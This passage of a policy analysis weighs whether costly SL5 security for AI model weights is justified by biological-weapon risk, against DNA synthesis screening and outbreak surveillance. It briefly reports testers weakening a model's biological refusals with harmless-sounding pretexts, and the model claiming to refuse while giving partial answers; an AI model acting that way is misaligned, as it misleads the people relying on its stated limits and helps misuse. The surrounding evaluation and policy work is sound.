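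The six experts taken alone expected a much smaller change, from 5,000 deaths to 7,000, but with virus discovery their median was 68,000, somewhat above his. All the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons, so their broad agreement only modestly supports his numbers. On several factors, individual reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

Righetti concludes that risks of this size would call for "action, but not overreaction", and he favours safeguards against misuse, such as automated filters and controlled access. He doesn't assess whether developers should protect their weights against states. His estimates measure the danger of a capable model that everyone can use, and a theft might never make a model that widely available.

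### Why the headline figure may be too low for an expected-value calculation

Righetti's estimates of deaths a year are medians from 100,000 simulations. In each simulation, a computer picked a value for every factor from its range and multiplied the values together. Half the results were above the median and half below. Because he reports the median, his estimates are lower than the figures you get by multiplying his probabilities by his average of 2.5 million deaths. His baseline probability of 0.15% would give 3,750 deaths a year, but he reports 2,000. The 1.05% probability in his main AI scenario would give about 26,000, but he reports 14,000.

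A median can be far below an average when a few outcomes are enormous. Righetti gave his reviewers a stylised example in which an epidemic has a 50% chance of killing 10,000 people, a 40% chance of killing 100,000 and a 10% chance of killing 10 million. The median is no higher than 100,000 deaths, but the average is about 1.05 million (he printed 1.4 million), almost all of it from the worst outcome.

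The 2.5 million deaths in his model are an average of this kind. The median of the same distribution is only about 1 million, which is the main reason the simulations' median is lower than the simple product.

An expected-value calculation needs the average. Righetti does not report it, but it can be roughly estimated from his ranges. If the simulated results follow a lognormal distribution, a curve with a long upper tail that he uses for several of his factors, the average is about four times the median. Expected deaths would then rise from about 8,000 to about 58,000 a year in the main AI scenario. The increase would be around 50,000 rather than 12,000, which at the same price per death comes to over $400 billion a year.

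That larger number is no more certain than the smaller one, because it depends on the probabilities of extreme outcomes that nobody has observed. Righetti warned his reviewers about errors in both directions. In his stylised example, a curve that left out the worst outcomes put the average at 0.4 million deaths, while one that made them too likely put it at 2.7 million. A government could reasonably cap the worst case, but it should choose the cap openly rather than use the median, which gives the worst outcomes very little weight.

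### A higher estimate, and an argument for open release

A simpler calculation starts from COVID-19, which killed perhaps 30 million people. An AI safety researcher considered models that could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons, and guessed that if companies published the weights instead of keeping the models behind good safeguards, the annual chance of a similar pandemic would rise by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. The researcher put the expected toll at around 100,000 extra deaths a year.

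A rise of 0.1 percentage points would give 30,000 deaths, so the rest of the estimate must come from a larger rise in probability or from pandemics worse than COVID-19. The researcher expected a small chance of very lethal outbreaks to account for most of the total, and thought that one well-publicised attack might inspire others. The estimate is about eight times Righetti's headline increase, but only about twice the rough average that his ranges imply. Part of the apparent disagreement may therefore come from comparing a median with a mean.

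Even so, the researcher thought that publishing such models might do more good than harm, because it could reduce the risk of people losing control of much more capable AI systems later. Open weights let outside researchers examine and modify a model in ways that a company's service usually prevents, and they may make the public more aware of what AI can do. The researcher put the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30% and expected AI to kill perhaps 20% of humanity. With eight billion people alive, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths, so reducing the danger by one part in 16,000 would offset 100,000 deaths.

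Such a small reduction is impossible to measure, which is the argument's weak point. Open weights could also increase the danger by helping more people advance AI capabilities. One critic found little sign that safety researchers had used the largest open models. The researcher did not campaign for release, and accepted that the balance would change if companies gave outsiders better access or if models could greatly speed up the development of new weapons.

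The argument also gives no reason to tolerate theft, which would carry some of the biological risk of open release without the benefits that might justify that risk. A government that steals a model and keeps it secret does not help outside safety researchers or inform the public.

### From free access to theft

Righetti's $100 billion figure and the estimate of 100,000 deaths both concern models that anyone can use without effective safeguards. To find what SL5 is worth, we have to estimate how much a theft would increase that kind of access, and for how long. The following example does this with mostly invented inputs, to show which inputs matter.

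Suppose that without SL5 a leading state has a 30% chance each year of stealing a model that meets the conditions of Righetti's main AI scenario, and that SL5 cuts this to 5%. After a theft, there is a 10% chance that the weights leak to people who would misuse them. The leak adds risk for four months, until an open-weight model offers the same help. During those months, the added risk is as great as if everyone had the model, which is $100 billion a year.

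SL5 therefore prevents 0.25 × 0.1 × 0.33, or about 0.8%, of that annual harm. The benefit is roughly $0.8 billion a year.

If SL5 costs $20 billion to build and $1 billion a year to run, the total over ten years is $30 billion, or an average of $3 billion a year. With these inputs, SL5 costs nearly four times as much as it saves through this route. The next table shows how much each input would have to change, with the others held fixed, for the benefit to equal the cost.

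| Input | Value in the example | Value at which SL5 breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| Annual chance of theft that SL5 removes | 25 points | 90 points, which is impossible if the starting chance is 30% |
| Chance that a stolen model leaks to misusers | 10% | 36% |
| Lead over open-weight models | 4 months | About 14 months |
| Annual harm while misusers have the model | $100 billion | $360 billion |
| Ten-year cost of SL5 | $30 billion | About $8 billion |

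Even if SL5 eliminated the entire 30% chance of theft, it would save only $1 billion a year, so a better estimate of that chance could not by itself justify SL5. Different values for the other inputs could change that conclusion, and the annual harm has by far the widest range in Righetti's model.

His virus discovery scenario reverses the recommendation. With the increase rounded down to $400 billion a year, SL5 prevents about $3.3 billion of harm a year, slightly more than it costs. Using the rough average instead of the median has nearly the same effect in the main scenario, because the extra 50,000 deaths a year are valued at about as much as the increase with virus discovery. An analyst can therefore change the recommendation by reporting the average of the same simulations instead of the median, without any new evidence about AI.

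The margin is small in both cases, and several simplifications in the example favour SL5. A leak to one armed group would not give millions of people access. If it created only a tenth of the danger of free access, the benefit would fall from $0.8 billion to $0.08 billion in the main scenario, and from $3.3 billion to $0.33 billion with virus discovery. If a thief lost the weights five months after stealing them, the leak would add no danger if an open-weight model had caught up after four. The example also counts ten years of benefits, although a facility that took three years to build would protect nothing during construction.

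The comparison also depends on the security the developer would otherwise have. If SL4 alone would cut the annual chance of theft from 30% to 10%, most of the benefit in the example might come from that cheaper protection, and moving up to SL5 would remove only another five points. In the main scenario, that extra step would save about $0.17 billion a year, which the government should compare with the extra cost of SL5 over SL4.

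Other changes would favour SL5. Several companies might hold models worth stealing, and one facility might protect them all. The lead over open-weight models might grow if their developers began to withhold the most dangerous capabilities. Varying only the chance of a leak and the length of the lead moves the benefit from about $0.1 billion a year, with a 3% chance and a two-month lead, to $7.5 billion, with a 30% chance and a one-year lead. The result is therefore too uncertain to settle whether SL5 is justified. But someone who supports SL5 because of leaks to lone attackers has to expect frequent leaks, a long lead or very large harms.

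### The state's own use of a stolen model

The example leaves out the possibility that the state would use the stolen AI model in its own weapons programme. Righetti excludes states from his risk model and says they need a separate analysis. Adding a state to his table would not work, because states already employ the kind of biologists whose scarcity keeps his probabilities low. The danger would depend instead on the state's military plans, its fear of retaliation and how safely it ran its laboratories.

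A break-even calculation can still show how much this omission matters. In the main scenario, SL5's costs exceed its benefits by about $2.2 billion a year. At the same price per death, an epidemic with Righetti's average of 2.5 million deaths would cost about $22 trillion. SL5 would therefore break even if it reduced the annual probability of such an epidemic by a further one in 10,000, whether the state released the virus deliberately or by accident.

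That probability is very small, but it is still not a safe assumption. If SL5 removed a one-in-1,000 chance each year, the benefit would be about $22 billion, far more than SL5 would cost. If it removed a one-in-a-million chance, the benefit would be only about $22 million. Righetti's evidence about lone attackers cannot show which figure is closer to the truth. A government would need intelligence about particular weapons programmes to narrow the range.

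## The case that the costs exceed the added risk

Critics of the biological case for SL5 argue that only the risk added by stealing model weights should count. They think this added risk is small because an attacker could get much the same help from a free model or an experienced scientist. A government that accepts this argument can reject the biological case for SL5 without finding that SL5's costs are enormous.

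This argument comes mostly from writing about whether companies should publish their weights. Much of it, though not all, also applies to theft.

### The marginal-risk test

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the argument its usual form. They proposed that anyone who claims an open-weight model is dangerous should work through six steps:

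1. Name the threat, the likely attackers and their resources.
2. Describe the risk that exists without open-weight models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Give evidence that open-weight models add to the risk.
5. Consider how easily defenders could respond to the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" applies its steps for assessing the added risk of open models to seven published studies of misuse, and judges six incomplete, including the one on biological weapons. A model might describe dangerous viruses accurately, for instance, but so does the public internet. The paper adds that an incomplete study is not necessarily wrong.

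Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to two uses of AI. They found little added risk from automated searches for software flaws but considerable added risk from fake sexual images of real people, which open-weight models had made much easier for non-experts to produce.

They also admitted that the test cannot weigh added risk against benefits or account for dangers nobody has yet imagined. The test can therefore support only the critics' claim about added risk, and the costs need a separate estimate.

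Theft of a model usually adds less risk than publication, but it can add more if the stolen version contains dangerous knowledge that the company would have removed before publishing.

### How the US government applied it

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, reported to President Biden on whether the government should restrict open-weight models. Its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), drew on 332 public comments and counted a risk as marginal only if it exceeded the risk from each of three sources: similar models with closed weights, other technologies such as search engines, and models already published.

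These conditions are hard to meet in the case of theft. A stolen copy would have to be more dangerous than the same model used through its developer's service, and more dangerous than the internet and every model that people can already download.

NTIA found that no model of the time, open or closed, gave more help with biological weapons than public information online. It concluded that the evidence could not show either that restrictions on publishing weights were warranted or that they would never be. It asked the government to keep monitoring the risk, and in particular how long open-weight models took to match the best closed ones. Officials could then treat the closed models as an early warning and restrict publication if the danger grew.

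Waiting for evidence of danger before acting works better for decisions about publishing model weights than for protecting them from theft. A government that sees a warning can ask a company not to publish its next model, but a secure data centre takes three years to build, and a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights in that time. NTIA itself warned that evidence of danger might appear only after a dangerous model existed.

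NTIA also cautioned that the existence of one unsafe model does not make it wise to distribute another. The test has a weakness when many developers use it in turn. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), for example, found that a coding model from Meta did no better than other open-weight models on tests of biology and chemistry. That is a sensible reason to think that one release adds little danger. But if each new model is allowed to be slightly more capable than the last, every release looks harmless while the total danger rises. A fixed baseline, such as OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021, avoids this problem.

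### What reviews of the biological evidence found

Peppin, Reuel and colleagues made an early and influential case for the sceptical view in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024). Several of them worked for AI developers, including Cohere and Mistral. They reviewed research on chatbots, which could give an attacker information and help with planning, and on specialised tools, which could help an attacker design or analyse biological molecules. Studies comparing chatbots with the internet had found either no statistically significant uplift or a "minor" uplift of unclear significance. The specialised tools still failed in unexpected ways and lacked data.

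Their more lasting point was that getting information is an early step in a long chain. An attacker must also obtain materials, do the physical work, test the result and release it, and the studies had barely examined whether AI helped with those stages. Peppin and colleagues wanted researchers to analyse the whole chain before governments built policy on one part of it. They called biological harm from AI "a future risk rather than an immediate threat", and wrote that dismissing the risk altogether would be irresponsible.

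The judgement about existing chatbots is out of date, because the studies under review tested older models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. In April 2026, SecureBio, a non-profit that works on pandemic preparedness, tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that it outscored every human expert who had taken SecureBio's test of practical virology. The point about the chain still holds, because a high score on written questions is far from success in a laboratory.

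Lalitha Sundaram, who studies biological risk at Cambridge, also doubts that written instructions from a chatbot could replace tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people acquire by doing the work. Scholars have long argued that weapons programmes depend on this skill. She cites a 2025 report by the US National Academies, which found that AI could help design some simple biological molecules but that the tools available then could not design a new virus. The report added that better tools would not necessarily make the step from computer to laboratory easier. Sundaram does expect that interactive AI training and automated laboratories might lower this barrier.

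Two later reviews show that researchers have made little progress in measuring the added risk. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) still called the counterfactual risk of open-weight models unclear. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) found that most evaluations did not systematically compare models with existing alternatives. Critics can therefore point out that nobody has shown a theft would add much risk, but they have no measurement showing that it would add little.

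### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models are the critics' best reason for expecting the added risk to be small. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into one index of general capability. In May 2026 it found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. The gap in scores was about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

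With a lag this short, security mainly delays the danger, and many thefts would gain the thief less than four months. If a theft is equally likely at any point in the year after a model's release, only a third of thefts happen while the model is still ahead, and those gain an average of two months. The average across all thefts is about three weeks. If the lag were eight months, two-thirds of thefts would happen in time and gain an average of four months, raising the overall average to nearly 12 weeks. The exact length of the lag therefore matters, because doubling it quadruples the value of security in this example.

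This reasoning applies to a single theft at a random time. A state with lasting access to a developer's network could take each new model as soon as training ended, perhaps well before release, and so stay at least four months ahead of the public. For that state, the lag measures how much better the stolen model is than what the public has. Four months of progress may add little danger in most years, but a great deal in the year when models become able to do something attackers badly need.

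A few extra months might also give defenders time to prepare. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* describes a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that a shorter lag leaves less time to get ready for new cyberattacks. This argument has real force in cybersecurity, because companies can fix some software in weeks. It is weaker in biology, because a new vaccine or a law on the sale of synthetic DNA usually takes much longer than four months. To rely on it, a supporter of SL5 would need to show what biological defenders could finish in the extra time and have a plan for doing so.

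### Whether open models will keep up

Developers may also stop publishing their best models. The lag results from decisions by a few companies, mostly Chinese, and some of them already hold models back. According to Epoch AI, Alibaba published the weights of one large model in July 2025, but two months later it offered another, Qwen3-Max, only through its own service. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of tests of how well AI agents do biological tasks, supports withholding some of the most dangerous capabilities from widely available models while giving vetted researchers access. If developers consistently withheld such capabilities, a stolen model could stay ahead of published ones for years.

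Critics can answer that nobody can withdraw the models already published, so a change of policy would protect only capabilities those models lack. The American government also has little control over what Chinese companies release. Still, a possible change of policy matters somewhat because SL5 takes years to build. A developer that starts today needs to know how open the best models will be in 2029, and how far open models lag in 2026 is weak evidence about that.

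This reasoning can be circular. One company may decide against strong security because rivals publish comparable models, while a rival publishes because it expects the closed models to leak anyway. Each is right that its own decision adds little risk, but together they remove a protection that might have worked.

### Why the lag in biology may differ

The four-month figure comes from general tests, but the lag of open-weight models varies by field. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months for cyberattack skills in October 2026, and about seven months for a test of reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The Decoder reports that the AI Security Institute measured a lag of four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten for most of 2025.

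General tests may also understate the gap between open-weight and closed models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compared results on public tests with results on private ones, which developers cannot train for. It found that public tests understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Part of that difference may have arisen because outside companies ran the open models badly in the private tests. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, notes that indices like Epoch's use simple, standard set-ups, while people increasingly use models with software designed to improve their performance.

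The few results on biology suggest that open-weight models are only a short time behind closed ones. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the non-profit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) describes a comparison OpenAI made before publishing an open-weight model in August 2025. The model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological troubleshooting, and two Chinese open-weight models did about as well.

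Those tests mostly cover what general-purpose models know. A state interested in novel weapons might care more about specialised abilities, and the lag there could grow because outsiders cannot easily copy a model trained on data that nobody else has. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI)'s *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) forecasts that shortages of biological data will widen the gap between open and proprietary systems. NTI's Nikki Teran notes that companies are building closed datasets, and that OpenAI and Anthropic now sell life-science products through programmes that control who gets access.

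Four months is therefore a reasonable guess for general biological knowledge but a poor one for the abilities that might matter most to a state. Researchers could improve on both guesses with fairly little work. SecureBio already publishes a biology index that uses the same method as Epoch's, and anyone with the index scores and the models' release dates could estimate a lag.

### Misusing an ordinary account

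An attacker could also try to use the model through its developer's service, by hiding the purpose of the questions or finding wording that gets past the safeguards. If that works, stealing the weights would give the attacker little more.

SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5 lend this some support. The model usually withheld practical detail on dangerous topics, but testers could sometimes weaken its refusals by giving a harmless-sounding reason. It also sometimes said it was refusing and then gave part of the answer. OpenAI had switched off its separate biological filter for these tests, and the testers did not try at length to defeat the safeguards, so the results cannot show how easily someone could misuse the public version.

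Supporters of SL5 reply that a stolen copy has no outside safeguards. The strength of this reply depends on the developer. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* found that the least cautious model refused under 10% of dangerous biological questions and the most cautious refused almost all of them. An attacker would gain little by stealing the least cautious model instead of opening an account, but might gain a lot by stealing the most cautious one. Improving a service's safeguards therefore makes the underlying weights more worth stealing.

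The reply that a stolen model lacks safeguards does not work when the comparison is with open-weight models, because anyone can remove their safeguards too. The best of them refused fewer than half of SecureBio's dangerous questions, and GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks that SaferAI gave it. Missing safeguards make a stolen model more dangerous than access through an account, but the added risk over a free download comes only from the stolen model's greater ability.

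An experiment could measure how much more help people get from an unrestricted copy of a model than from an account on the public service. Researchers would give one group accounts and time to work around the safeguards, give another group the unrestricted copy, and compare how much useful help each got on harmless substitute tasks. NTIA listed the underlying question as unresolved in 2024, and the companies best placed to answer it may not want to publish how far their safeguards fall short.

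### Models a state can train for itself

A state that can defeat any security below SL5 may have little need to steal a model. China is the clearest example, because its companies made the leading open-weight models in Epoch's data, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and Z.ai's GLM-5.1. The Chinese government can use these without stealing anything, and may have access to better models that the companies have not released. Stealing an American model would therefore advance China's general capability by roughly the public lag at most, unless American developers also have much stronger unreleased models. States without strong AI companies can download the Chinese open-weight models.

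Stolen weights would be worth more to Chinese companies as a source of ideas for improving their own models. Their theft would be a serious commercial and military loss, but it would affect biological risk only indirectly.

This argument is stronger than the one about accounts because it does not depend on how well safeguards work. It has the same weakness as the lag estimates, because a Chinese model that matches an American one on general tests may still be behind in biology.

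### What a weapons programme already knows

Critics add that state weapons programmes already employ experienced biologists. Peppin and colleagues concluded that the risk from specialised biological tools was mainly limited to states and other sophisticated users, because few others had the skills and money to use them.

That conclusion complicates the wider case against SL5, because it implies that amateurs pose less risk and that the remaining risk comes from the actors SL5 is meant to stop. Critics must therefore also show that a model would add little to what a state can already do.

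The history of state programmes partly supports this case. Peppin and colleagues report that even experts with government funding find it hard to produce a disease with the characteristics they want, and they quote Soviet weapons scientists on the difficulty of creating new strains of bacteria. An AI model might have helped a great deal if the programmes lacked people with the right expertise, but better advice would not have removed the difficulty if it came from slow and unpredictable physical testing. Sundaram expects how much a model helps to depend on the stage of work, the programme's existing abilities and how well its staff can use outside knowledge.

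Some specialists who doubt the danger from novices still worry about experts. Most of the biosecurity specialists interviewed for Transformer's early 2026 article *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* were more concerned about sophisticated actors than about beginners. SecureBio thought that GPT-5.5's general answers probably limited its value to novices, but that the model might still help experienced scientists see where a project was likely to get stuck. Both are expert judgements, and neither measures what a state would gain.

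The public evidence cannot settle this. A useful trial would have to run for months and compare teams of experienced scientists, with and without a model, on difficult but harmless projects. Even that would not show what a particular government lacks. Transformer quotes Anthropic admitting that it has a limited understanding of the relevant attackers, partly because it cannot see restricted information.

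A state that would benefit from expert help might get it from its own companies' models a few months later. The critics therefore need to show only that a state's gain from theft would be brief, not that it would gain nothing. The dispute then returns to how long those companies' models would take to catch up in specialised biology.

### Why biological attacks have been rare

The critics' last argument is that few people want to carry out a biological attack. Transformer notes that American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedicine every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history is still the anthrax letters of 2001, which killed five people. Steph Batalis, of Georgetown University, observes that having the skills to use a biological weapon does not necessarily make someone want to. David Manheim, founder of a non-profit concerned with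 long-term risks, says that most people do not want to commit terrorism at all. If lack of motive is what limits attacks, a stolen model that supplies skill will change little.

The usual reply is that the skill barrier helped produce this record. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* argues that long training and restricted access kept the number of capable people small, and that AI could now make amateurs capable. People who want to kill at random are unlikely to spend a decade earning a doctorate first, so the good behaviour of those with doctorates may reveal little about everyone else.

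To judge between these views, researchers would need to know how many people have given up on such an attack only because they lacked the skill. Batalis counts fewer than two dozen biological attacks in history, too few to show whether a lack of knowledge was the barrier.

The absence of a man-made epidemic is only weak evidence that the risk is low. If the chance had been 1% a year since 2001, there would still have been about a 78% chance of seeing none in 25 years. At 0.1% a year, it would have been about 98%. The record is therefore little help in choosing between these two rates, although the difference between them is roughly as large as the increase that Righetti expects from AI.

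Righetti's estimates already assume that only a tiny fraction of capable people would attempt an attack, so critics or governments that use his figures would count the rarity of attacks twice if they reduced the figures further because most biologists are peaceful. The evidence on willingness to attack is so thin that the critics' case is stronger when it rests on open-weight models, whose abilities researchers can test.

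## The case for funding DNA synthesis screening and outbreak detection first

Defences that work no matter who holds the weights become more attractive if attackers can soon download a model about as helpful as a stolen one. An attacker still needs biological material, and an outbreak does most damage when it spreads unnoticed. Some biosecurity specialists would therefore spend first on checking orders for synthetic DNA, detecting outbreaks early and preparing hospitals and vaccines. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays comments from the journal *Science* in which Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University called DNA screening one tool among many. She argued for more spending on measures that help in any pandemic, natural or man-made.

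More than 50 specialists made a broader version of this case at a roundtable in Washington in June 2025. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), they considered a developer's own safeguards necessary but insufficient, and thought the most practical measures lay outside the model. Some described early detection as "no-regret" capacity because it reduces harm from many kinds of outbreak. The participants wanted to add layers of defence, but did not propose leaving the weights unprotected. To show that biodefence should come first, one would also have to compare what extra money or effort would achieve there with what it would achieve in protecting weights.

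One argument for funding DNA screening first is that very few people work on it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026), published by the American think tank IFP, counts fewer than 50 people worldwide who work full time on the security of DNA synthesis. By comparison, an AI company with 1,000 employees would have 52 people in security if it matched the 5.2% share that Anthropic reported in 2025. The count comes from staff at Sentinel Bio, which funds screening work, and they want more people to join the field. If the count is roughly right, ten more engineers would probably make a bigger difference working on DNA synthesis security than at a leading AI company.

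### How DNA synthesis screening works

Laboratories routinely buy DNA made to order. A researcher sends the sequence as text, and a company makes the molecule and ships it. A company that screens its orders checks what was ordered and who ordered it.

Companies check orders mostly with software that compares the requested sequence with a database of sequences linked to dangerous pathogens and toxins. To check the customer, the company looks at the buyer's employer and past publications, and whether the buyer is on any sanctions lists. The company can then ship the order, ask for more information, or refuse and tell the police. Good records also let investigators trace a purchase later, which may deter some buyers.

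IFP and its research partners compared more than 200 points at which governments might obstruct a biological attack, and found none as promising as synthetic DNA. Almost every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires it, and a DNA order reveals more about the buyer's purpose than an order for ordinary laboratory equipment does. Only about 200 companies make gene-length DNA. But the comparison covered only the biological supply chain, so it does not show whether screening is a better investment than protecting model weights.

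The software check costs little, but someone has to decide what counts as dangerous. According to IFP, no government had issued a detailed enough standard as of June 2026, so companies used different databases. Screening delays honest researchers if the database is too broad and misses real threats if it is too narrow. A 2025 study also found gaps in screening software, which its makers have since largely patched.

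IFP wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen orders by 2030, with 90% of suppliers recognising dangerous orders in realistic tests. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen, their checks catch 90% of dangerous orders, and attackers cannot tell which suppliers screen. An attacker's first attempt then fails 72% of the time. If every failure leads to an arrest or persuades the attacker to give up, 28% of attackers succeed. If only half of the failures stop the attacker, and the other attackers keep trying, about 44% succeed. Reporting suspicious orders to the police therefore matters almost as much as refusing them.

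IFP compares screening to a hidden tracking device for cars, which it credits with a sharp fall in thefts even though fewer than 2% of cars carried one. The comparison is too encouraging, because a habitual thief will eventually steal a car with a tracker, while an attacker may need to succeed only once. IFP's own model is a better guide. It predicts that patchy screening brings almost no benefit, and that the benefit grows rapidly only once more than 50 to 60% of suppliers screen.

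### How biosurveillance buys time

Doctors may not recognise a new disease until several patients with unusual symptoms have reached hospital. Biosurveillance is meant to detect outbreaks earlier. In one method, technicians sequence the genetic material in wastewater instead of testing only for known diseases, so they may spot an unfamiliar virus. The UK government's *UK Biological Security Strategy implementation report* (2026) describes early work using this method on wastewater and patients' samples, and a "Biothreats Radar" that gives officials real-time data on biological incidents.

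Early warning is valuable because epidemics grow exponentially. If cases double every four days and monitoring finds the outbreak 12 days sooner, officials face one-eighth as many infections when they begin to respond. That may let them trace contacts and stop the outbreak. If they can only slow it, the final death toll will fall by much less than seven-eighths, because vaccinating a population takes far longer than 12 days. According to IFP, low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate coverage after COVID-19 vaccines became available.

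False alarms are the main practical difficulty. BioWatch, an American programme meant to detect biological attacks on cities, often reacted to natural microbes, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that this undermined trust in it. Even if each test had only a 1-in-1,000 chance of a false alarm, a system that tested 1,000 sites every week would produce about one a week, while a real attack might come once in decades. Officials therefore need a quick second test to check each alarm, or they will learn to ignore them.

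The best argument for surveillance is that it works whatever caused the outbreak. If a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 happens once a century and kills 30 million people, the average toll is 300,000 deaths a year. Righetti's headline estimate, for his main scenario, is that AI adds about 12,000 deaths a year. Surveillance that cut deaths from pandemics like COVID-19 by 4% would save as many lives as preventing all of those added deaths. If AI instead adds 50,000 deaths a year, as a rough average of his simulations suggests, surveillance would need to cut deaths from such pandemics by 17% to save as many lives.

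### What the measures cost

Much of the published evidence on cost comes from people who want more screening. Sentinel Bio helped to pay for RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026), though the paper set out to compare policies without recommending one. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank that works on extreme risks, published a similar analysis for the UK in December 2025. The two national totals in the table are calculated from the net benefits and benefit-cost ratios that IFP and RAND published, assuming the two measures cover the same items.

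| Measure | Cost | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Checking one customer | $1.18 with AI help, $14.04 with a human reviewer | A study cited by IFP, whose authors fund screening work |
| Checking one flagged order | €100 | RAND's cautious assumption |
| Mandatory screening in the EU | About €0.9 billion a year | Implied by RAND's results |
| Mandatory screening in the UK | About £60 million a year | Implied by the think tank's results, as IFP reports them |
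| UK pandemic preparedness strategy | About £1 billion | UK government |
| SL5 facilities | Tens of billions of dollars | Proposals for building them |

A typical gene-length order costs $70 to $210, so a human check adds 7% to 20% to the price, and an AI-assisted check adds less than 2%. RAND's total is much larger than the cost of these checks because it also counts research that screening would delay, change or drive out of the EU. RAND considers its compliance cost estimates conservative and notes that some companies now report about $20 for a customer check.

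According to RAND, mandatory screening would bring the EU €6 of benefit for every €1 spent, and a net benefit of €4.6 billion a year. That net benefit would fall to about €1.1 billion if the rules applied only to EU-funded research and procurement, and to €193 million if screening stayed voluntary. In the British analysis, the benefit was £3.50 for every £1 spent. Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026), in *Competitive Compliance*, expect broadly similar results in the United States, but they base this on the British analysis.

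These ratios are less certain than they look. RAND's implied benefit per resident is more than three times the British one, though the two analyses cover similar measures in similar economies. Righetti's median estimate without AI is 2,000 deaths a year worldwide from lone attackers. If EU screening prevented half the EU's share of those deaths, the benefit at his price per death would be about $0.5 billion a year, less than RAND's implied cost. That estimate leaves out accidents and economic losses such as damage to farming, which RAND counts, and AI could raise the number of deaths several times over. The value of screening depends on the same disputed probabilities as the value of SL5, but screening reduces the risk from all lone attackers who need to buy DNA, while SL5 reduces only the part that a stolen model adds.

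The costs of surveillance, stockpiles and protective equipment are harder to compare with the cost of SL5 because governments usually report them within larger programmes. The British strategy, for example, covers much more than wastewater. Britain's health protection agency, UKHSA, estimates that each £1 spent on the agency brings £7.20 of benefit, with a range from £5 to £21. It averaged the results of 117 papers, weighted by how much it spends on each activity. UKHSA was estimating its own value, and the figure covers the whole agency, so it is weak evidence of what one more pound for wastewater sequencing would achieve.

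In the earlier example, SL5 returned about 28 cents of biological benefit per dollar by preventing leaks to lone attackers. Screening looks at least 12 times better on these figures, but the SL5 example used invented inputs and the screening estimates come largely from supporters. The programmes also differ greatly in size. The implied cost of twenty years of mandatory screening in Britain is about £1.2 billion, so a government could pay for it and still have nearly all of an SL5 budget left. Only larger biodefence programmes, such as vaccine factories and stockpiles, could use the rest.

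### The law in late 2026

The US government issued voluntary guidance on screening DNA synthesis orders in 2010, and *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026) traces the later changes. In April 2024, the White House made federal life-science funding conditional on researchers buying only from suppliers that screen, according to ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. Suppliers could simply declare that they screened. On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace that framework within 90 days. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) was still asking the White House whether a replacement existed.

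The White House issued a DNA synthesis screening policy on 5 November 2026. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that anyone who receives federal life-science funding may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified, check their customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. A benchtop machine must not run any job that a verified screener has not authorised, apart from limited offline use under conditions that NIST has checked. Researchers who break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

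The policy does not bind laboratories and companies that take no federal money. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology welcomed it, according to 王, but hoped it would lead suppliers to screen every customer. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do the work in time. A later administration could also revise the policy without Congress.

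Bills before Congress would go further. The U.S. Senate's *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026* would direct the Secretary of Commerce to regulate the security of DNA synthesis. NTI wants Congress to combine the Senate bill with a House bill, H.R. 10197, and to cover every supplier, whether or not the customer receives federal funds. Both bills were still pending in mid-November and will lapse unless they are enacted before the present Congress ends in January 2027.

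No EU-wide law requires DNA synthesis screening, although the European Commission's proposed Biotech Act would. Britain has named mandatory screening a priority. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a minister told the House of Lords in February that the government had invited the Centre for Long-Term Resilience to present its analysis to officials. In June, IFP reported that governments had yet to put any mandate into effect.

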